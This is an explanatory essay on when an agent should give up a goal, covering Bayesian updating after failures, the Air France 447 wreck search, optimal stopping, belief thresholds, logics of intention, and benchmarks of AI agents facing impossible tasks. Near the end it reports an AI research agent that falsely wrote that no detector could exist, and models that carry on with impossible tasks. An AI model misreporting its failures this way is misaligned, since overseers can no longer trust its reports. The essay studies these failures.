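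These two numbers don't always fall together. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) discusses searches in which success on the next attempt becomes more likely even as success overall becomes less likely. Suppose Willie never overlooks a bottle and is 80% sure that there is one in one of four crates, each equally likely. As it finds more crates empty, its chance of finding the bottle in the next crate rises from 0.20 to 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50, while its credence that there is a bottle at all falls from 0.80 to 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50. If the fourth crate is empty too, that credence falls to zero.

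Willie's credence reaches zero only because we assumed that Willie never overlooks a bottle. If Willie has a 10% chance of missing a bottle in a crate it checks, its credence falls only to 0.29 after it searches all four crates.

### Cromwell's rule

Cromwell's rule is the principle that you shouldn't give anything a credence of exactly 0 or 1 unless it is logically false or logically true. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 implored the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be wrong. Lindley's example was that we should leave a tiny chance that the moon is made of green cheese. Otherwise, we would have to remain unconvinced even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

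The formula shows why. If p₀ is 0 or 1, the credence never changes, so if Willie starts out certain that the shop is open, even a thousand unanswered calls won't lower its credence. If p₀ is in between, the credence can reach 0 only if q = 1, meaning that a single attempt would be certain to succeed if the goal were reachable. Real attempts are rarely that reliable, and when they aren't, no finite number of failures should make an agent certain that its goal is unreachable.

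If Willie has a persistent goal and follows Cromwell's rule, no number of unanswered calls will make it drop the goal unless its designer lets it treat a small enough chance of success as zero. How small that chance must be depends partly on the time and other resources another call would take.

The rule also applies to proofs. Willie can in principle be certain that "if this description of the house is right, there is no plan", because that can be a logical truth. But logic doesn't guarantee that the description is right. If Willie gives the description a credence of 0.95, the proof justifies a credence of at least 0.95 that the goal is unreachable, but it doesn't justify a credence of 1.

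### What breaks the calculation

Twenty failures brought Willie's credence down to 0.003, which seems close enough to zero for most purposes. But that figure depends on assumptions that are easy to get wrong. The table shows what Willie's credence should be if we change one assumption at a time and keep the starting credence at 0.80.

| Failed calls | Original assumptions | q is only 0.1 | Willie doesn't know q | Willie's phone may be broken | There may be another way to order |
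|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

If Willie overestimates q, the chance that an open shop answers a call, it gives up hope too quickly. When an open shop answers only one call in ten, twenty failures aren't very surprising, and Willie's credence that the shop is open should still be 0.33.

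Willie could instead treat q as unknown. In the fourth column, it starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each failure is then also evidence that q is low, because a shop that answers most calls would probably have picked up by now. Later failures are therefore weaker evidence that the goal is unreachable. After 5 calls, the credence happens to be the same as under the original assumptions, but after 20 it is about fifty times higher.

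Failures with a shared cause weaken the evidence even more. The fifth column assumes a 20% chance that Willie's phone is broken and no call will ever go through. (If the phone works, a call to an open shop succeeds with probability 0.375, so the first call to an open shop still has a 0.3 chance of success.) The credence soon levels off at about 0.44. By then, Willie can be fairly sure that either the shop has closed or the phone is broken, but it can't find out which by calling the shop again. Calling a friend would be much more informative.

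The last column covers routes the agent hasn't thought of. Suppose 0.1 of Willie's initial 0.8 is for the possibility that the shop no longer takes calls but accepts orders some other way. Failed calls aren't evidence against that possibility, so Willie's credence levels off at about 0.33. If Willie had never considered that there might be another way, it would in effect have given that possibility a credence of zero and ended up at 0.003 again.

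It's hard to put a number on routes the agent hasn't thought of, which is perhaps the best reason to distrust a very low credence from this formula, particularly if the agent has tried only one approach. An agent often learns less from twenty attempts of the same kind than from two of different kinds.

### The search for Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, calculated that the wreck had to be within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. Searchers took almost two years to find it.

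Aircraft and ships searched the surface for almost six days before finding any debris. Two ships then spent 31 days towing underwater microphones to listen for the beacons on the plane's two flight recorders, and heard nothing. By then the beacons' batteries were about to run out, so listening was no longer a practical way to find the wreck. Other methods remained, and in August 2009 the BEA used sonar to scan an area that the ships with microphones had not covered.

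In April and May 2010, the BEA searched a rectangle north and west of the last known position. Oceanographers had traced the drift of bodies and debris backwards and concluded that there was a 95% chance the wreck was in this rectangle. The search teams didn't find it there, or in the areas to the south and west that they searched next.

The BEA then asked a group of search analysts to work out where the wreck was likely to be, given all the failures so far. The analysts knew that there was a wreck, but the reasoning is the same as in Willie's case. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how they represented their credences with 75,000 possible locations. For each failed search, they multiplied the credence in each location by the chance that the searchers would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to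 1.

Their starting probabilities combined three maps. One spread probability evenly over the 40-mile circle, and another used nine earlier accidents in which pilots had lost control at cruising altitude. They gave each of these a weight of 35%. The third map traced the drift of bodies backwards, and they gave it 30% because the ocean currents were so uncertain. The group broke Cromwell's rule by assigning a probability of exactly 1 to the wreck being inside the circle. This did no harm because the wreck was inside. If it had been outside, their calculation would have kept ruling out its true location, however many searches failed.

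However, they were careful not to overestimate q. They had learned from earlier searches that manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic about their equipment, so they never gave a sensor more than a 90% chance of detecting something within its range. They also found it suspicious that nobody had seen any debris on the surface for almost six days, so they assumed a 70% chance that the surface search had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

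The group had to allow for damage to the beacons that the microphones were meant to detect. From records of earlier crashes, they estimated that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one of them from within range was 0.92. If a crash would destroy both or neither, the chance was only 0.72. The group gave the second possibility three times as much weight and arrived at 0.77. So when a ship passed within range of a location and its microphones picked up nothing, they multiplied their credence in that location by 0.23.

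The distinction matters even more when a ship passes the same place twice. If the beacons survive or fail together, these figures give a 28% chance of missing a wreck on one pass. Treating two passes as independent would reduce this to about 8%. But a dead beacon sends no signal on either pass, so the true chance of missing the wreck is at least 20%.

The group still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed neither had worked. On that assumption, silence was not evidence against the places where ships had already listened, so those places regained their earlier probability. In 2011, the BEA began a new search near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week. It lay in an area that the microphones had covered thoroughly and that the second map had rated as highly probable. According to BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), a ship had towed a microphone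 within about 2,350 metres of one beacon on 22 June 2009 and within about 2,000 metres of it the next day. The beacons' usual range was 2,000 to 3,000 metres.

In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, Welsh (2014) observes that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had assumed that it couldn't be in an area they had already searched. He also questions how much of the success was due to Bayesian methods. Stone and colleagues claim that the BEA could have found the wreck up to a year earlier by using these methods in 2010, but Welsh says it is hard to know whether a Bayesian analysis of the information used to choose the 2010 search rectangle would have indicated a different area.

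Stone and colleagues say they should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and of each location together, instead of drawing two maps. The silence would then have counted as evidence about the beacons too. If the wreck was within range of a microphone and the beacons survived or failed together, then by the group's own figures the silence should have raised the chance that both were dead from 20% to about 71%.

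It remains uncertain whether the beacons were dead. The BEA recovered one, which didn't produce a proper signal when investigators connected it to a charged battery. Stone and colleagues take this as a sign that the crash had damaged both. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, adds that the ships would very probably have heard a working beacon. The BEA, however, calls the examination inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the crash. Searchers never found the other beacon. The ships hadn't recorded the raw sound from their microphones, so nobody could check afterwards for a faint signal in the noise.

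## How unlikely must success be before the agent gives up?

Failed attempts rarely lower an agent's estimated probability of success to zero, so its threshold for giving up has to be above zero. The threshold should depend on how much success is worth and how many resources another attempt would take.

### The simplest threshold

Willie is still trying to order beer by telephone from a shop that may have closed down. Willie starts with a credence of 0.8 that the shop is open, and an open shop answers each call with probability q = 0.3. Suppose Willie's owner wants only one beer, which is worth V to them, and each call costs c in the same units.

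The next call succeeds only if the shop is open and somebody answers, so its chance of success is Willie's credence multiplied by q. On average, the call gains that chance multiplied by V. It is worth more than it costs when

> credence × q × V > c

and dividing both sides by qV gives the threshold:

> giving-up threshold = c / (qV)

If V = 100 and c = 2, the threshold is 2/30, or about 0.067. After 11 failures, Willie's credence is 0.073, which is just high enough to justify another call. After 12 failures it is 0.052, and Willie should stop. The formula leaves out the cost of the earlier calls because Willie can't get it back, so those calls matter only as evidence.

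Stopping may turn out to be a mistake. Before the first call, there is a 1.1% chance that the shop is open and will miss 12 calls in a row. Willie could reduce that risk by making more calls, but on average the extra calls would not be worth making.

If the beer were worth only 5, the threshold would be above 1, so Willie shouldn't call even if it knew the shop was open. If Willie is certain that the shop is open and qV exceeds c, it will never stop, because failures don't change a credence of 1. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the same formulas for software agents that search old records for a missing detail, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. The paper rules out certainty that the detail is in the records, so that an agent that keeps failing will eventually stop.

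### Why looking one step ahead is enough

The formula considers one call at a time, but in this example, a call that isn't worth making by itself isn't worth making as the start of a longer series either. Willie makes the second call only if the first one fails, and by then its credence is lower, so the second call is worth even less than the first. If the first call has negative expected value, so does every later call, and so does the whole series.

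The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that a *one-stage look-ahead rule* is optimal if the problem is *monotone* and the number of possible attempts is limited. The rule compares stopping now with making one more attempt and then stopping. A problem is monotone if, once stopping now is the better option in this comparison, it remains better at every later stage, whatever happens in between.

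Willie can make any number of calls, so we also have to check that a high limit would make almost no difference. Ross (1968) proves this for a family of search problems in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*. Limiting the agent to n attempts lowers its average payoff by at most D²/(nc), where D is the most it can gain from a single attempt. For Willie, D is 98 and c is 2, so the loss is at most 4,802/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

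Ross also proves that an agent should never stop while at least one possible next attempt is worth more than it costs. This holds whether or not the problem is monotone, so an agent that looks only one step ahead may stop too early but never too late.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early when a failure makes the next attempt more promising. For example, Willie was 80% sure that there was a bottle in one of four crates. Suppose it gains 100 points for finding the bottle and loses 22 for each crate it opens. The first crate has a 20% chance of containing the bottle, so opening it gains 20 points on average, which is less than the 22 lost, and the agent would stop. But each empty crate raises the chance that the bottle is in the next one. If Willie keeps going until it finds the bottle or runs out of crates, it will open 2.8 crates on average, losing about 62 points and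 gaining 80, so it should start searching.

Looking two steps ahead isn't always enough either. In one of Ross's examples, an object worth 100 is in one of two boxes, and each search costs 50. The object is in the first box with probability 0.4, and a search there is certain to find it if so. It is in the second with probability 0.6, but a search there then has only a 65% chance of finding it. The best plan with two searches loses 1 on average, while a plan with three gains about 2. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* covers a version where the object may be somewhere that nobody can search, and the agent pays a penalty for stopping without finding it. Under a certain condition on the penalty, an agent with m places to search needs to look only m steps ahead.

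### How the stakes affect the number of attempts

We can combine the threshold with the formula for Willie's credence to find when it should stop. It is after the first n failures for which

> n ≥ ln( (p₀ / (1 − p₀)) × (qV − c) / c ) / −ln(1 − q)

where p₀ is the starting credence and ln is the natural logarithm. With V = 100, the right-hand side is 11.3, so Willie stops after 12 failures.

If the beer is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.00067 and Willie stops after 25 failures. If it is worth a million, he stops after 38. Each hundredfold rise in value adds about 13 calls, because 13 failures divide the odds that the shop is open by about a hundred. The number of calls therefore grows with the logarithm of the value, although it has no upper limit if the value has none. This helps a designer who isn't sure what a goal is worth, because an estimate of V that is wrong by a factor of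 ten leads Willie to make only six or seven calls too many or too few.

However, the number of calls grows this slowly only if Willie knows q. Suppose Willie starts by treating every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n failures, its credence that the shop is open is 4/(n + 5), and the chance that an open shop answers the next call is 1/(n + 2). Willie should continue while the product of these, multiplied by V, exceeds c. It then stops after 11 failures if the beer is worth 100, almost the same as before, but after 138 if the beer is worth 10,000. The number of calls now grows roughly with the square root of the beer's value, because even after many failures the shop may be open but seldom answer.

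The threshold also depends on the agent's alternatives. Suppose that when Willie stops calling, it can buy a beer at a petrol station, which is worth 50 after the extra expense. An answered call then improves on the alternative by only 50, so the threshold doubles to 0.133, and Willie stops after 10 failures instead of 12. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which a searcher who already holds a fallback offer stops when its belief passes a cut-off that depends on the offer's value.

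Instead of searching again, the agents that Wang and colleagues study can ask a person, who is busy and may take a while to answer. Once such an agent has finished the rest of its task, two thresholds for the number of failed searches determine whether it should search again or ask. An agent that still has other work may do better to ask sooner, since it can do that work while it waits.

### When success keeps paying

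A single beer satisfied the owner, but sometimes one success leads to a continuing benefit. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies this case using a "two-armed bandit", named after slot machines. An agent can pull a safe arm, which pays a steady income s, or a risky arm, which is either good or bad. A good risky arm pays lump sums at random times, λ times a year on average, giving an average income g higher than s. A bad one never pays anything. The first payment therefore proves that the risky arm is good, and the agent's credence that it is good falls the longer the agent pulls it without being paid.

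One of their examples is an oil company choosing between an old field and an unexplored one. The old field earns 10 a year. If the new field is good, it will yield a discovery worth 80 every two years on average, or 40 a year. The company starts with a credence of 0.5 that the new field is good, and it discounts future income at 5% a year.

A short-sighted company would compare only the income it expects right now. It would leave the new field when its credence fell below s/g, which is 10/40, or 0.25. Keller and colleagues show that the best cut-off for a single agent is lower:

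> cut-off = μs / ( (μ + 1)(g − s) + μs )

Here μ is the discount rate divided by λ, or 0.1 for the oil company. The cut-off is therefore 1/34, or about 0.029.

The threshold is so much lower because a first discovery brings more than oil worth 80. The company also learns that the field is good, so it can go on earning 30 a year more than it would at the old field. At a discount rate of 5%, that extra income is worth 600 today, which makes the discovery worth 680 in total. The company gives up 10 a year to look for it, and a good field yields 0.5 discoveries a year, so the formula c/(qV) gives 10/(0.5 × 680), which is also 1/34. The formula that worked for the beer therefore works here too, provided V includes everything that follows from success and not just the 80 that the short-sighted company counts.

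A company that finds nothing leaves after 2.2 years if it is short-sighted and after 7 if it is far-sighted. The short-sighted company would abandon a third of all good fields, and the far-sighted one only about 3%. Keller and colleagues note that such mistakes become rarer as the agent becomes more patient or the safe arm becomes less attractive, but some always remain.

Agents may also stop too early because they hope others will do the searching. If two such companies could see each other's results and cooperated, they should keep exploring until their credence fell to 0.016. Keller and colleagues find that if each company instead looks after its own interests and both follow the same strategy, they stop at 0.029, as a single company would.

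### When the agent doesn't know how hard the problem is

In these models, the agent never returns to an option it has abandoned. An agent that is unsure how difficult its problem is may do so. In Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), an agent can pay to think up a new approach at any time, but it doesn't know whether an approach is valid or flawed, or whether the problem is easy or hard. Valid approaches take longer to succeed on a hard problem, and flawed ones never succeed.

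Suppose a chemist is trying to make a new superconductor. She spends a month on one recipe without success, concludes that it is probably flawed, and tries several others, which also fail. She now has reason to think the problem is hard. On a hard problem, a month is too short to tell a good recipe from a bad one, so she should go back to the first. Wu shows that the best strategy alternates between new approaches and old ones in this way. If she had known from the start how hard the problem was, she would never have had a reason to go back.

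Whether the chemist should ever stop inventing new recipes depends on what "hard" means. In Wu's model, a hard problem may be one that no approach will ever solve, so after enough failures a new recipe is no longer worth trying. But if hard problems are merely slow, and a slow success would still be worth the effort, then no number of failures gives her a reason to stop, because the next recipe is worth trying even if she becomes convinced that the problem is hard.

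### A fixed threshold for belief

So far, we have used a threshold to decide when to stop trying. Philosophers have also proposed a threshold for when a credence is high enough to count as a belief. If we could define the impossibility belief this way, an agent with a persistent goal could give up without being certain that the goal was impossible.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the "received view" is that you believe something only if your credence in it is 1. Roorda objected that this commits people to absurd bets. You may well believe that Millard Fillmore was the 13th President of the United States, but if your credence were 1, you should accept a bet that pays a dollar if you are right and costs a million if you are wrong. Most people would refuse, and it seems odd to conclude that they don't believe Fillmore was the 13th President.

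The *Lockean thesis*, which the philosopher Richard Foley named after John Locke, lowers the requirement. Under it, you should believe something exactly when your credence in it is at least t, where t is between ½ and 1. If t = 0.99, Willie believes that the shop has closed once its credence that the shop is open is 0.01 or less, which happens after 17 failed calls regardless of how much the beer is worth.

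The philosopher Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox* shows what can go wrong. Suppose Willie knows for certain that exactly one of 1,000 crates contains a bottle of beer, and that each crate is equally likely to be the one.

1. Willie's credence that the first crate is empty is 0.999, which is above 0.99, so Willie believes that it is empty.
2. The same is true of every other crate.
3. If Willie believes several things separately, it seems that it should also believe them all together. So Willie believes that all 1,000 crates are empty.
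4. But Willie also believes that one of them contains a bottle.

An agent that reasoned this way could give up on a beer it knew was there. Raising t doesn't help, because for any t below 1 the same paradox arises with enough crates.

The paradox is a particular problem for logics of intention, which build in step 3. If two statements are each true in all of the agent's belief-accessible worlds, so is their combination. A designer might try to make belief less demanding by ignoring every world with a probability below 1%, but each world in this example has a probability of 0.1%, so Willie would have no worlds left.

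Kyburg himself rejected step 3, so that Willie can believe each crate is empty without believing that they all are. Other philosophers keep step 3 and restrict which high credences count as beliefs. Douven, for example, excludes credences in statements that belong to a set whose members undermine one another. If Willie learned that 999 crates were empty, it would know that the last one wasn't, so on Douven's view it shouldn't believe that any particular crate is empty.

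Korb showed that restrictions like this exclude far too much. Let A be any statement you are almost sure of, such as "the shop has closed". For each crate, the statement "either A is false or this crate is empty" is very likely, because the crate is very likely to be empty. But if all of these statements are true, A must be false, since the crates can't all be empty. So A also belongs to a set whose members undermine one another, and the restriction prevents you from believing anything you aren't certain of.

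Leitgeb requires belief to be *stable*, meaning that your credence must stay high when you learn anything you don't already believe to be false. Willie's credence that the first crate is empty would drop to 0.5 if Willie learned that the bottle was in one of the first two, so this belief isn't stable. Leitgeb's theory avoids the paradox and keeps step 3, but lets the threshold t vary with the context.

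### Should the stakes affect what the agent believes?

If t can vary, perhaps it should depend on what is at stake. That would explain the bet about Millard Fillmore, because the risk of losing a million dollars could raise t until you no longer counted as believing that he was the 13th President. It would also keep belief in line with action. If Willie set t to 1 − c/(qV), it would believe that the beer was unreachable exactly when it should stop calling.

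But Willie's beliefs about the shop would then depend on how much the owner wants a beer. Suppose Willie has made 12 calls and believes that the shop has closed. The owner then says that the beer is worth 10,000, not 100. Willie would have to stop believing that the shop had closed, though it has learned nothing new about the shop. If the beer were worth only 10, t would be 0.33, so Willie would "believe" that the shop had closed while thinking it more likely to be open. The Lockean thesis rules this out because it requires t to be above ½.

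One could still argue that stakes have a smaller effect on belief, but that wouldn't make believing a goal unreachable the same as having a good reason to stop. For deciding when to give up, it seems better to base the agent's beliefs on evidence alone and let the stakes affect only what it does.

### Stopping is not the same as believing the goal impossible

The table shows when Willie should stop calling for a beer, depending on the beer's value, and whether it then believes the shop has closed. Each call costs 2, and the threshold for belief is fixed at t = 0.99.

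| Value of the beer | Giving-up threshold | Failures before stopping | Credence that the shop is open | Believes it has closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.66 | No |
| 100 | 0.067 | 12 | 0.052 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.00067 | 25 | 0.0005 | Yes, since the 17th failure |

When the beer is worth 10, Willie is right to stop after two calls because another call isn't worth the effort, even though Willie still thinks the shop is probably open.

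After 20 failed calls, Willie believes with a credence of 0.997 that the shop has closed. But when the beer is worth 10,000, another call still gains 9.5 on average and costs 2, so he should make it. Similarly, a rescue team may believe that a buried skier is dead and be right to keep digging.

With t = 0.99, the two thresholds coincide only if the beer is worth about 333 times the cost of a call. An agent that always gave up when it believed its goal unreachable would treat every goal as if it were worth that much. It would waste effort on trivial goals and abandon important ones too soon.

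An agent may also stop because it has learned all it can from one method. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that Willie's phone is broken, and that a call from a working phone to an open shop succeeds with probability 0.375 instead of 0.3. With V = 100 and c = 2, Willie should stop calling after 8 failures. By then, its credence that the shop is open and the phone works is only 0.04, so another call would gain about 1.5 on average and cost 2. But its credence that the shop is open is still 0.47, so it should try to order some other way.

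*Scientific Promise* (2026) makes a similar distinction for experiments. An experiment is *feasible* if scientists can conduct it, and *pursuitworthy* if they should, given the costs, the likely results and the other experiments they could do instead. In practice the line isn't always sharp, because scientists start to ask whether an experiment is feasible when it costs too much.

The theory of persistent goals allows both judgements if the goal includes a reason, as in the version by Levesque and colleagues. Suppose Willie's reason for pursuing the beer is that the beer is worth another attempt. When Willie stops believing this, it can drop the goal without claiming that the beer is unreachable. The designer can then keep a strict standard for when Willie believes a goal is impossible, so that realism doesn't force it to abandon a valuable goal merely because success is unlikely.

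The distinction also affects what the agent should tell other people. If Willie stopped after two calls because the beer wasn't worth more calls, it should say so, because the owner can then decide to keep calling. The owner probably won't if Willie reports that no beer is available. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an AI agent that made this kind of mistake. After its early attempts to build a detector failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, instead of starting again with a different approach. The researchers think they may have contributed to the mistake by requiring a paper and giving the agent no way to abstain.

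## What becomes of an agent that never concludes a goal is impossible?

In the basic logics of intention, an agent that never concludes its persistent goal is impossible can stop pursuing it only by believing that it has succeeded. If the goal really is impossible, that belief is false. The agent can't give up merely because another attempt would take too much effort. An agent that works with probabilities has other ways to stop, but it can still keep pursuing a hopeless goal for different reasons.

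### What "fanatical" means

Writers on agents often call an agent that never concludes a goal is impossible "fanatical", but they don't all mean the same thing by the word. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes used it for an agent with a persistent goal, which does drop the goal if it concludes the goal is impossible. Rao and Georgeff use the word in the same way when they describe the theory of persistent goals.

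Later writers removed the agent's option to give up a goal. In *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, Braubach and Pokahr describe an agent with "blind (fanatical)" commitment, which keeps its goals until they succeed. They contrast it with a single-minded agent, which also abandons goals "on failure", although a failed attempt doesn't make a goal unreachable.

Philosophers who study decisions under uncertainty use "fanatical" in a third way, to describe anyone who would give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a vastly larger one. Someone can hold this view about the value of gambles without being stubborn about any particular goal.

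### Why a blind agent must come to believe it has succeeded

Rao and Georgeff proved what happens to a blindly committed agent that doesn't keep its intentions forever. The proof combines the axiom of blind commitment with one further assumption:

> **No infinite deferral:** INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ)

Here φ can be any statement. The axiom means that on every branch of the future, the agent eventually stops intending whatever it intends. It doesn't require the agent to do anything before the intention ends, although its name suggests a ban on procrastination.

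Let p be "the owner has a beer", and suppose that Willie intends to bring p about.

1. By blind commitment, there are only two kinds of branch. On one kind, Willie keeps the intention until it believes the owner has a beer. On the other, it keeps the intention forever.
2. By the ban on infinite deferral, the intention ends on every branch, so there are no branches of the second kind.
3. Therefore, on every branch, Willie comes to believe that the owner has a beer.

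These steps hold whether or not there is any beer. Even if the house has none, all the shops have closed for good and the owner will never have a beer, Willie still ends up believing that the owner has one. The only way to avoid that conclusion is to drop the ban on infinite deferral and let Willie keep the intention forever. A blind agent with an impossible goal therefore either pursues it forever or comes to believe falsely that it has succeeded.

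Rao and Georgeff add that if a blind agent's intentions always end and its beliefs are all true, it must achieve whatever it intends. Such an agent can't intend the impossible, because the assumptions would then contradict each other. A designer who wants to build one must ensure that it never adopts an impossible goal, so somebody must judge which goals are impossible before the agent starts.

Allowing an agent to drop impossible goals doesn't help if it never concludes that a goal is impossible. Rao and Georgeff prove a second version of the theorem for single-minded agents, which may stop when they no longer believe the goal possible. If such an agent keeps believing the goal possible until it believes it has succeeded, and its intentions always end, it must eventually believe it has succeeded, just as a blind agent must. A Willie that always has one more shop to call, and so never doubts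 that it could get a beer, is no better off than a blind Willie.

The theorem describes which ways a commitment can end once the others are ruled out. It doesn't predict that frustrated agents will deceive themselves. The proof doesn't involve evidence, and Rao and Georgeff point out that the result is the same whether or not the agent acts intentionally. A Willie that stood still in the kitchen would satisfy the theorem just as well as one that searched the house.

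Suppose a courier's app lets him end a job only by pressing "Delivered". If he gets a parcel for an address that doesn't exist, he can carry it around forever or press the button. The app's designers didn't intend him to lie, but they gave him no other way to end the job. He knows he hasn't delivered the parcel, so pressing the button is a false report, not a false belief. The difference matters when testing real agents, because a test can usually record only the report.

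An agent that never gives up a goal doesn't have to keep working on it. Braubach and Pokahr want agents to be able to keep a goal without acting on it. One kind is an *interest goal*, such as wanting your football team to win. You can't make the team win, but you can hope it does and avoid doing anything that would make it lose. Another is a *long-term goal*, for which the agent has no suitable plan yet but expects to find one later.

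An idle goal of this kind uses little effort, but in Braubach and Pokahr's design it still counts as active, so the agent won't take up a conflicting goal unless that goal is more important. The agent also has to check from time to time whether a plan has become available. If the goal is impossible, the agent gives up other opportunities and gains nothing. Braubach and Pokahr therefore say that even these goals shouldn't stay in the agent forever, and they leave it to the programmer to specify when such a goal fails.

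### Getting Helmut Kohl up Mount Everest

Cohen and Levesque have a similar theorem, which they call "From persistence to eventualities". In the notation used earlier, it reads:

> P-GOAL(x, p) ∧ □COMPETENT(x, p) ∧ ¬BEFORE( BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ) → ◇p

Suppose that an agent x has a persistent goal that p, and that COMPETENT(x, p) holds, meaning that if x believes p, then p is true. If x doesn't come to believe p is impossible before dropping the goal, then p will come true.

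The proof assumes "no infinite persistence", meaning that the agent will eventually stop choosing p. By the definition of a persistent goal, the agent can stop only once it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. The theorem rules out the second belief, so the agent must come to believe p. Since it is never wrong about that, p is true.

The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that, by this theorem, goals come true without anyone doing anything. Creel quotes his example of the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh says he could easily have this as a persistent goal, be competent about it, and never come to believe that Kohl won't get there. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, though neither he nor Singh needs to try.

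Strictly speaking, Singh can't have this state of mind as easily as he claims. Under the logic's assumption of no infinite persistence, he must eventually drop the goal. If Kohl never climbs Everest and Singh isn't mistaken about that, Singh can drop the goal only by concluding that Kohl never will. But Singh's complaint is still fair. "Agents don't persist forever" sounds like a modest claim about minds, and combining it with a few more claims about minds shouldn't produce a result about whether Kohl climbs Everest.

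The theorem is more useful when we read it backwards. If p never comes true, an agent with the persistent goal that p must conclude that p is impossible, be wrong about p, or violate the assumption by persisting forever. Rao and Georgeff's blind agent can't give up a goal by concluding that it is impossible, so only the last two outcomes are open to it.

According to Creel, Singh identified two gaps in the theory. It rules out endless persistence but allows endless procrastination, and it lacks a "fairness" assumption that an agent that keeps attempting an action will eventually succeed. Fairness would be a poor addition for our purposes because it is false whenever the action can't succeed, which is when the agent ought to stop.

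Creel and colleagues deal with the procrastination. They distinguish two strengths of intention:

- An agent *weakly* intends p if it has a persistent goal to have done something that brings p about. It doesn't need a plan.
- An agent *strongly* intends p if, in addition, it believes that it is now carrying out an action that will bring p about.

They then add an assumption that is also called "no infinite deferral" but differs from Rao and Georgeff's axiom. If an agent has a persistent goal and doesn't come to believe the goal impossible before dropping it, the agent must at some point strongly intend it. If the agent is right that its action will work, that action then makes p true. This rules out Singh's example, in which Kohl gets up Everest by sitting at his desk and wishing.

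When the goal is impossible, this repair changes the agent's mistake. An agent that never concludes the goal is impossible must now, at some point, believe that it is in the middle of an action that will succeed. This mistake is more natural than believing it has already succeeded, since people who start a doomed project usually expect it to work.

The new assumption is still too strong for an agent that knows it is taking a chance. Creel and colleagues say that an agent with a strong intention doesn't allow for any future in which the intention fails. When Willie telephones a shop that answers three calls in ten, it allows for failure every time, so it never has a strong intention to get a beer. Under the new assumption, Willie could drop the goal only after becoming certain that some attempt would succeed or that none ever would.

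The assumption also covers too many goals. Under it, a football fan who never gives up hope must eventually believe that she herself is about to make her team win. Creel's earlier thesis avoids this by applying the assumption only to weak intentions, and it restricts the ban on infinite persistence in the same way. That version seems better. Adding an assumption to a logic never removes a theorem, so the restricted ban, not the new assumption, blocks Singh's example. Wanting Kohl to be on Everest isn't an intention to put him there, so the restricted theory doesn't force that goal to end.

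### How AI agents respond to impossible tasks

These theorems follow from their assumptions, so no experiment can confirm or refute them. But we can test whether existing agents notice that a task is impossible, and what they do when they don't.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, known as tools. They made impossible tasks from possible ones in four existing collections. They had three models do each task, then removed the tools that all three had used when they succeeded. An agent that had to make a payment, for example, might lose the tool for making payments. This gave them 1,036 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that about 95% were impossible with the remaining tools.

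The researchers told nine models to judge, before starting each task, whether it was feasible and to answer "STOP" if it wasn't. The *false continue rate* is the share of impossible tasks on which a model carried on. The table shows this rate for five of the models, averaged over the four collections. It also shows the average number of tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) each model used when it stopped and when it carried on and failed.

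| Model | False continue rate | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it failed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 | 5.0 |

Of the nine models, GPT-5.5 did best and Qwen3.5-9B did worst. The models did especially badly on customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, perhaps because these take many steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 99% of these tasks.

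Larger models weren't always better at stopping. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the rate of failing to stop fell as the models got bigger, but in the older Llama 3.1 family it was much higher for the largest model than for the next largest. The largest Llama model tended to offer partial answers or other suggestions when it should have stopped.

Having one model plan the task and another carry it out lowered the false continue rate to an average of about 12% over eight pairs (range 2.6% to 19.6%), compared with 49% over the nine single models. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the planner has to list what the task requires before work starts, so it notices what is missing. Changing the planner made much more difference than changing the model that carried out the plan.

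A program that answered "STOP" to everything would get a perfect false continue rate of 0%. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by using pairs of tasks that are identical except for one change that gives the agent a reason not to act. The agent gets credit only if it acts in one and refrains in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

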